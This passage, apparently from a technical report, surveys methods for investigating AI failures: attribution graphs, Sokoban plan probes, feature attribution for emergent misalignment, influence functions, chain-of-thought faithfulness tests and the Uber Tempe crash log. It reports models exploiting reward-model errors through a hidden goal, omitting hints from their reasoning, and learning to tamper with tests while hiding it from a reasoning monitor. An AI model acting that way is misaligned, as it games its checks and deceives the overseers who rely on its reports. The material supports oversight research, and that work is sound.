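Sometimes the graph omits the part of the computation an engineer needs. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that a feature on the right option led the model to answer "B", but not how the model had recognised 1945 as right. That happened through attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. The researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled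 words were error nodes.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If the model recognises a name but doesn't know what was asked, it may invent an answer because these features are inactive. An engineer would have to look for an event that did not happen, as the doctor in the TEIRESIAS session looked for a missing rule. To find such features, Lindsey and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

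The published examples are selected successes, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as existence proofs. A successful example, backed by changes to the original model, is good evidence that the model used a particular mechanism on that prompt. It doesn't show how often the model uses that mechanism or how often the method would find it. An engineer can't choose which failures to investigate. If the method works on one in four, 20 failures would yield about five useful graphs, and perhaps fewer, because failures often involve unusual inputs and transcoders tend to be less accurate on those.

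### Automation and larger claims in 2026

Much of the later work tries to reduce the manual labour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a program that writes variants of a prompt, usually four or five, so that researchers can see which features respond to which idea. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole procedure, including the grouping and labelling, and tests it on questions about state capitals. It also cites a study that found a very similar route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, so this two-step route is not unique to Claude.

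Researchers have also traced networks that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process both pictures and text, but human experts still pick out the final circuit. For image generators, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 between the contributions in a graph and the effects of removing their sources from the original model. Computing one graph on a single processor took an average of 46 minutes for one generator and 23 minutes for another. That is fast enough to examine a single failure, but too slow to trace every decision of a working agent.

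*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applies circuit tracing to how agents manage their memories. In the smallest of four models, the researchers did not find a circuit for extracting information. To check whether an inaccurate replacement model was the reason, they compared its most likely next token with the original model's. The two agreed 98.7% of the time, so the researchers concluded that a poor replacement could not explain the missing circuit.

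### When a replacement skips a step

However, matching outputs are weak evidence that two models use the same mechanisms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an attribution graph explains the replacement model, and explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a small network whose steps the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and computes

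(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

The network's first layer determines whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and its second layer combines the two results. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. The transcoder's first-layer features had become a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the final answer. If the fault were in the second layer, an engineer relying on a graph based on this transcoder would look in the wrong place.

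Training can favor such shortcuts because each transcoder feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, and the training penalty falls mostly on the number of active features. Once a first-layer feature is active, using it for a later result too adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in a later layer. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that this design can merge steps that are separate in the original model. They chose it partly because it produces shorter paths, averaging 2.3 links compared with 3.7 for transcoders that write to only one layer.

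The longer online version of the study looks for the same pattern in real language models. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, nearly all the contributions in the graphs came from the first two layers. In both models, single-layer transcoders gave a much more even spread across layers. These results fit the theory, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true steps in either model.

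In the discussion below the study, one reader argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That standard may be enough for someone who wants to forecast the model's behaviour, but an engineer who wants to repair a particular step also has to know that the step exists. The engineer could make graphs with both kinds of transcoder and investigate where the graphs differ.

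The best defence of circuit tracing is that researchers test its graphs on the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the original model answered "Sacramento", and that result holds whatever mechanism the transcoder itself uses. But such a test confirms only the links it covers, and it can't confirm the finer details of a graph because researchers usually change a whole group of features by a large amount.

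Similar doubts apply to other ways of finding readable circuits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes circuits that researchers had interpreted but whose faithfulness was only 0.21. A score of 1 would mean that the circuit, with everything outside it set to its average value, performs as well as the whole model. These circuits relied heavily on parts that nobody had interpreted. Another approach is to train models with very few connections so that their circuits are easier to read. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication of this work and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations.

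Some researchers are trying to avoid replacement models. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* describes a method that divides up the model's own weights instead of its activations. The method can treat attention and MLPs in the same way, which might fill the gap in cases like the multiple-choice question.

### Plans inside Sokoban-playing networks

A network trained by reinforcement learning is closer to the robot at the ledge. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The training was "model-free", meaning nobody gave the network a separate program to predict the results of its moves.

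The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would store two things about each square:

- whether the player will step onto it, and from which direction
- whether the player will push a box off it, and in which direction

The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never. To read the answers from the network's activations, the researchers trained linear probes, programs that compute one weighted sum of the activations for each answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. A probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 games, using the agent's later moves as the right answers, and tested them on 1,000 other games.

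The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, and they had very few weights, so they probably decoded plans already in the network rather than computing them.

When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing. The network does three rounds of computation before each move, and the arrows changed as it computed. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, and then a longer one that worked. An engineer could record the blocked route as a rejected alternative.

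Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the arrows to choose its moves, which these observations alone would not show. By changing the activations that represented the plan, they could make the agent form and carry out a different plan of their choosing. This is evidence that the plans affect the agent's behaviour.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a Sokoban network builds its plans. They found that particular groups of activations, which they call path channels, represent future moves. The weights between these channels extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path reaches an obstacle, the network adds negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so that another path can take its place.

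Together, these studies come fairly close to listing the steps in an agent's decision. Suppose the agent pushes a box into a corner and can no longer finish the puzzle. A record of the arrows would show whether it had planned that push or had failed to carry out a different plan. If it had planned the push, the negative values might show whether the network had registered the wall.

But Taufeeque and colleagues call their account of the network partial, and a record of the plan would not always show why the network preferred it to another. The probes also find only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. Choosing what to look for is easier in Sokoban than in most tasks, because the network's activations are laid out like the board and the important concepts concern single squares. The robot at the ledge has no such grid, and an engineer would first have to guess whether it represents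 height, slope, colour or something without a name.

### Tracing bad answers to features

Some researchers have started with an unwanted output and traced it to features inside the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, using a model given extra training on inaccurate health information. The model also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

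They used a sparse autoencoder, which, like a transcoder, describes activations as a combination of a few features. It had about 2 million features, too many to remove one at a time. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each feature on a given answer:

*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* stands for the activations on this prompt, *ā* for their average over many prompts, and *d* for the feature's direction. The loss measures how unlikely the answer is under the model, and *g* is the rate at which the loss changes with the activations. If a feature is 4 units stronger than average and each unit lowers the loss of a bad answer by 0.2, *δ* is 0.8 for that answer. If each unit lowers the loss of a good answer to the same prompt by 0.05, the good answer's *δ* is 0.2. The difference of 0.6 suggests that the feature favoured the bad answer.

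Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over 35 pairs of good and bad answers and picked the 100 features with the highest scores. They then weakened each feature in the faulty model, strengthened it in a healthy one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the features changed how often the models gave harmful answers. This method found such features more often than picking the ones whose activations differed most between the two models.

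In a second case, another model sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it should not have. The researchers compared 148 pairs of answers, and the same feature ranked highest as in the first case. Strengthening it increased harmful answers by 53% and unwanted agreement by 40%. The researchers called the feature "provocative" because it was most active on angry political writing. Without this analysis, an engineer would probably have treated the two faults as unrelated.

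The formula assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate as a feature gets stronger, which is not always true, so the tests with altered features are essential. They show that strengthening the "provocative" feature can produce bad answers, but they do not explain why training made it more active. Training may also have changed other features. In a related experiment, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakened features associated with a helpful assistant, and that these features have a causal effect on good behaviour.

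Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Language models often get their training rewards from another program, a reward model, which may wrongly prefer certain answers. The model with the hidden goal had read documents describing such errors and had learned to exploit them. One feature that represented these errors was active in all 100 test conversations with a user, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format.

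| Unwanted behaviour | Before | After suppressing the features for reward-model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it had just written | 48% | 12% |
| Adding advice to call the emergency number 9-1-1 to an answer about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Adding advice to vote to the same answer | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The soup example shows why an engineer should not stop at one successful change. Suppressing the features for reward-model errors removed the chocolate, but most of the support for "chocolate" in the graph came from other paths, which were active in any conversation about recipes. The model had learned the chocolate habit directly as well as through its general goal, so an engineer who suppressed only those features could later find chocolate in other recipes.

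Circuit tracing may also help find mistakes in a model's reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) proposes that correct and incorrect reasoning steps leave different patterns in attribution graphs. The researchers trained a program to tell these patterns apart, and in some cases corrected a faulty step by changing individual features. The patterns differed between types of task, so an engineer would need examples of known errors for each type.

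In most of these cases, the investigators knew roughly what was wrong before they started, often because someone had planted the fault. When they had to discover the behaviour or rule themselves, as in *AuditBench* and *Pando*, tools that read activations helped much less reliably.

### Tracing a fault to training data with influence functions

Suppressing a feature may stop a bad answer, but the fault may lie in the training data. In the warehouse example, the engineer still had to search the photographs from the night the label network went wrong. Influence functions estimate how a network's output would have differed if a particular example had been missing from its training data.

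Suppose a very simple model predicts the same weight *w* for every crate. Its training data consist of 99 crates that weigh 10 kg and one that a worker recorded as 110 kg by mistake. Training picks the value with the smallest average squared error, which is the mean, 11 kg. Removing an example *z* from *n* training examples changes *w* by approximately

Δ*w* ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(*z*)

where *g*(*z*) is the rate at which the error on that example rises with *w*, and *H* measures how sharply the average error curves around its minimum. If the error is ½(*w* − *x*)² for a crate of recorded weight *x*, then *H* is 1, and *g* for the wrong entry is 11 − 110 = −99. The estimated change is −0.99, which gives 10.01 kg. Training again without the entry gives exactly 10 kg, so the estimate is very good. For one of the correct entries, *g* is 11 − 10 = 1 and the estimated change is only 0.01.

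Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested the method on a fault they introduced deliberately. Their model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They removed from the training data 20 children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. The model then made wrong predictions about many other children. For one of these predictions, the method identified the four remaining children as the most influential training patients, each with at least 30 times as much influence as the next patient.

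For a network with a billion weights, *H* is a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential training texts more often shared the answer's theme than its wording.

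Koh and Liang retrained small models without individual examples and found that their estimates predicted the results well. In larger neural networks, the match is often poor. Bae and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates better approximate how the network would change if training continued from its present weights with less emphasis on the example. The estimates can still help an engineer correct an existing network, but they are weaker evidence about how the network became faulty.

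### Searching the training data for matching text

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, takes the simpler approach of searching a language model's training data for passages that match its answer word for word. It works with the OLMo family of models, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish the trillions of tokens of text used in training. Within a few seconds, the program shows the documents containing the longest and most distinctive matches, ranked by relevance to the conversation. In one case, it found that a calculation in the model's answer to a mathematics problem appeared identically in the training data.

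Such a match shows only that the model could have learned the passage from that document, since the same words may occur in thousands of documents, or the model may have composed them from other material. The developers warn users not to treat the matches as causes. A search for exact wording will also miss a document from which the model learned the same false claim in other words.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Tyler Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared influence estimates with text search on a model with 8 billion parameters. Text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while influence estimates were better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer. The researchers tested this second effect by training the model briefly on each passage. Some of the influential passages did not contain the fact,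 and may only have made a certain name more familiar or a certain type of answer more likely. An engineer would therefore start with text search to check where a claim could have come from, and with influence estimates to change the model's behaviour.

### Testing a suspect by retraining

An engineer still needs an experiment to test what either method finds. Suppose influence estimates identify 12 photographs of strapped 8s that the warehouse staff labelled "3" by mistake. The engineer can go back to the version of the label network from before that night, correct the 12 labels, and repeat the training with everything else unchanged. If the new version reads the photograph from event 1 as "Dock 8", the wrong labels probably caused the misreading.

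Because the original scores were so close, the engineer should repeat the training several times with 12 randomly chosen photographs left out. If "Dock 8" also gets the top score in half of those runs, the result of correcting the labels is very little evidence that the wrong labels caused the error. Testing other photographs of strapped 8s would also help, because a real repair should improve the network's performance on them.

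If several photographs have the same wrong label, the engineer has to correct them as a group, because each one alone could fail the but-for test.

Retraining a large language model from scratch would cost too much for most investigations. If the fault comes from a short final stage of training, as the inaccurate health information did in OpenAI's experiment, an engineer can repeat only that stage, starting from the model saved before it.

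## Tests of written reasoning as a record of the decision

Circuit tracing and retraining require access to a model's weights, which users of a commercial model don't have. They may still have its chain of thought, the text the model wrote before it answered. Unlike the activations, this text looks like a list of decision steps, written in order and in ordinary language, and it costs almost nothing to store. An engineer can rely on it only as far as it is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the decision.

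### Why long problems leave written steps

A language model usually runs through its layers once per token, so in a model with 80 layers, a calculation can pass through at most 80 layers before the model produces the next token. Attention to earlier tokens doesn't lengthen this chain, because each layer can use only results from the layers below it. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it, so the answer depends on what it wrote.

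*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how well written reasoning records a model's decision. METR gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. One clue was an email about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. The answer to the hard problem was the pasta's original length plus 4, or 15. METR checked separately which clues a model could work out without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with clues that did require writing, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out.

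This is strong evidence that models write down the steps they need to write down. However, a model could pass the test by showing the right calculation while giving a false source for its numbers. An engineer could use such a text to find a mistake in the arithmetic, but not to find where a wrong number came from. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the rate in everyday work may differ.

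### What the text can leave out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's decisions. A model computes many things in parallel, but a text must present steps one at a time. The text may therefore describe only one of several computations that led to the answer, or one the model didn't perform, as when Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 in its addition.

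A model can also correct a mistake without writing that it did so. Suppose it has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side is 16, but then uses the correct length, 13, in the sum and gets 30. An engineer looking for errors would stop at the 16, although it had no effect on the answer.

Barez and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning contains "no obstacles ahead", engineers may look for a fault in the cameras instead of correcting the classification. The researchers estimate that 17 of 27 recent papers using written reasoning in autonomous systems presented it as a way to interpret the model.

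They accept that the text can give enough insight for a particular task without listing every internal computation, but they want researchers to check this with experiments.

### Planting a hint

One kind of experiment, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers know about. In the version that later studies use, it works like this:

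1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check how often the written reasoning discloses the hint's influence.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude disclosed the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

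Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using the same six types of hint but wording them differently. Young used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

| Type of hint | What the model saw | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A claim that a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
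| Metadata | A data field containing an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | A claim that the grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | A claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted answer always in first place | Too few cases |

The models' overall rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more texts as disclosure.

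The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on the judge. For the professor's hint, a method that mainly searched for keywords found disclosure in 97.3% of the texts, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9% of the same texts. A model might mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if it had reached that answer alone. An engineer who searches a log for the word "professor" would find the mention, but would still have to decide whether the hint affected the answer.

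Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers users see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and 0%. A trace should therefore include the reasoning, if the provider reveals it, as well as the explanation in the answer.

These results are compatible with METR's. The hints METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that the models could use them without writing anything. Disclosure rates were often low for such hints, but another language model could usually detect from the reasoning that the solver had used one. Across all hints, it detected 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. So the written reasoning can contain good evidence of what happened even if the model doesn't disclose it.

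### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete text as unfaithful. In tests of three small models, they separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text the model writes after seeing it.

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it has seen no hint. The researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and the probability rises to 30%. The hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points. They then remove the hint and insert the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present, although that reasoning never mentions the hint. If the probability is now 35%, the hint's effect through the text is 25 points.

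For the professor's hint, the effect through the text was above zero in every combination of model and task. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. An engineer reading such a text may find the step where the argument went wrong, but not the hint that caused the error. For the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. Zaman and Srivastava later extended their comparison of faithfulness tests to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering.

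They also had the models write many texts for each question. For one model and the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts disclosed the hint was close to 90%. For the other two types of hint, extra samples hardly helped. They take the 90% figure as evidence that many of the texts that omitted the hint were merely incomplete. But if each text independently has a 13% chance of disclosing the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%. An engineer investigating a failure has only the text from that run. More samples could suggest what to look for, but they are records of other runs.

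### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at various points and made the models answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations, and had another language model read the reasoning so far and report any answer it indicated. On easier questions, mostly factual recall, the probes and forced answers often revealed the final answer near the start, well before the model reading the text could identify it. The models then kept writing as if they were still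 deciding. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

Stopping the written reasoning once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. So when a decision is easy, much of the written reasoning may come after the decision it appears to explain.

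*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests single steps by removing one sentence at a time. In most of the general-purpose models it covers, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative", which may be too strong, because a sentence can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it, as each of the three units does in the small label network. For example, if two sentences contain the same fact, the answer may stay the same when either one is removed, so researchers should also remove them together.

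A changed answer can be misleading too. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models did better on some tasks after researchers added meaningless tokens such as "...", which let the model do more computation. If cutting the reasoning ruins an answer, the model may have needed the extra computation rather than the content. Researchers can check this by replacing the reasoning with the same number of meaningless tokens. The model may also behave strangely just because the edited text is unusual.

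### How training changes the record

Training can make an agent's written reasoning less faithful, particularly if the reward depends on what the reasoning contains. Suppose an agent is trained to repair programs and gets 1 point whenever the tests pass. It can repair the program 40% of the time, but it can always pass by tampering with the tests. To discourage tampering, the developers subtract half a point if the reasoning mentions it. Trying to repair the program then earns 0.4 points on average, while tampering earns 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't, so training can teach the agent to tamper without mentioning it.

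| What the agent does | Average reward before | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Tampers and doesn't write about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An agent gains nothing by leaving tampering out of its written reasoning until training penalises it for writing about tampering. Training then favours an agent that tampers without writing about it, and the engineer loses the sentence that would have revealed the fault. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to write harmless-looking text while still following a harmful strategy when the reward included a check of their reasoning.

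Leaving the text out of the reward avoids this pressure but doesn't guarantee disclosure. According to Young, Chen's team found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time. The training gave them no reason to mention the hints.

Other training seems to make written reasoning more faithful. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They also present evidence that reward models make responses less faithful, which may partly explain the difference.

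Developers also train models to reason in fewer words, since every token costs money. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested 15 combinations of model and training setting. In 11 of them, the reasoning became less useful for predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The main reason was usually that the models had become less consistent, which made their answers harder to predict from any explanation. The shorter text usually mattered less. The models mostly still disclosed outside influences, except when the training shortened the text drastically.

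One model predicted diabetes from patient records. At first, it answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training for brevity, it answered "yes" for about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but an engineer could no longer predict its answers from that explanation.

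Developers who train a model directly for faithfulness have to choose a measure of it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others. A model that learns to mention planted hints may still leave out other influences.

A newer model's written reasoning can be a worse record than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its reasoning is less able to detect what it is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease". OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra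 broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also concluded that developers need ways to examine models besides reading their reasoning.

Changes in design could reduce the need for written reasoning steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly and so allow longer calculations before the model has to write anything. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

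### Using the text after a failure

If a model writes that it made a mistake, the engineer should check that step first. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts in the model's confidence. They did not consistently find the shift at the same point in the response as the backtracking or realisation, so an admission may not mark exactly when the model's confidence shifted. The mistake may also have been harmless, like the 16 in the triangle problem, or may not have happened at all, as with the false confessions in *AuditBench*.

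It helps to separate claims about the world from claims about the model. An engineer can check the SQLite agent's explanation for the disappearing side file against the files and SQLite's documentation without knowing anything about the model. If the agent had written that it opened the database because it forgot about the side file, the log could confirm that it opened the database, but not that it had forgotten.

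A plausible reason is worth more than a guess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations from 18 models helped other models predict their decisions in similar cases. They scored the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

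But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and said it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An engineer can test a stated reason the same way, by changing the factor the model named and then one it didn't name. If only the unnamed factor changes the decision, the stated reason was probably wrong.

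Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading note influenced the agent, and that the agent would never disclose an influence that wasn't there. If it discloses real influences 39% of the time, its silence reduces the chance to

(0.5 × 0.61) / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5) ≈ 38%.

The result would be 9% with a disclosure rate of 90%, and still 49% with a rate of 2%. The engineer rarely knows the right rate, because it varies with the model and the type of influence. An omission from the written reasoning is more informative about a long calculation than about a simple choice, because the model would have had to write the calculation down.

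Opening the database at call 2 was a simple choice. If the reasoning before it doesn't mention the side file, the model may not have considered the danger, or it may have represented the danger internally without writing about it. The engineer can restore the files to their state before the call and run the agent from there, several times with "Opening the database may delete the side file" added to the reasoning and several times without it. If the agent copies the file first much more often with the added sentence, a warning in the instructions is worth trying, though the engineer still won't know what the model computed in the original run.

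## What investigators of real failures learned from records

After a serious failure, investigators often can't rerun the agent under the same conditions, so they depend on whatever records other people chose to keep. Two unusually well-documented cases are the crash of a self-driving test car in 2018 and an attack by language-model agents on a company's servers in 2026.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's log. The table shows how the system labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go. The first label came from radar, and the rest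 came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Several changes between vehicle and unknown object | Changes between standing still and the left lane |
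| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer enough room. The system then held back emergency braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was going 63 km/h. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

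The car had therefore detected Herzberg in time. The log helped the NTSB find out why it did not brake.

One fault was that whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Suppose a person is 7 metres to the left of the car's path, and 5.6 metres one second later. They are walking at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in another four seconds. If the label changes at the second position, the system has only that position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed, so it relies on how objects with the new label usually move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. The system therefore treated Herzberg as standing still or moving alongside the car while she was walking into the car's path.

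The system also never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not take jaywalking into account.

Another fault was in the rules for emergencies. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would merely make the collision less severe. At 1.2 seconds, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. With the strongest braking the system allowed, 7 m/s², its stopping distance from 70 km/h (19.3 m/s) was at least

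19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

The logged speeds also show roughly which repair would have mattered most. Braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. But 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped within about 42 metres under the same limits. Correctly predicting Herzberg's path at that point could therefore have prevented the crash.

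Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with emergency braking that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with this braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 km/h before hitting her in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a steady speed.

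After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Both this claim and the simulation came from companies with an interest in the result.

The driving system's log alone would not have explained the crash, because it doesn't show what the operator was doing. A camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds to one second before the impact. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber could have checked its operators' behaviour after each trip but rarely did.

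### Why the labels kept changing

The NTSB's timeline lists the labels but not the scores of the alternatives, or what in the sensor data led to each label. The first change, from vehicle to unknown object, coincided with the switch from radar to lidar. According to the timeline, all the later labels came from lidar, so a change of sensor does not explain the later changes, and the agency's description of the driving system gives no other reason for them. The agency's remark about jaywalking may explain why the system never used the label "pedestrian", but not why it switched between the other three.

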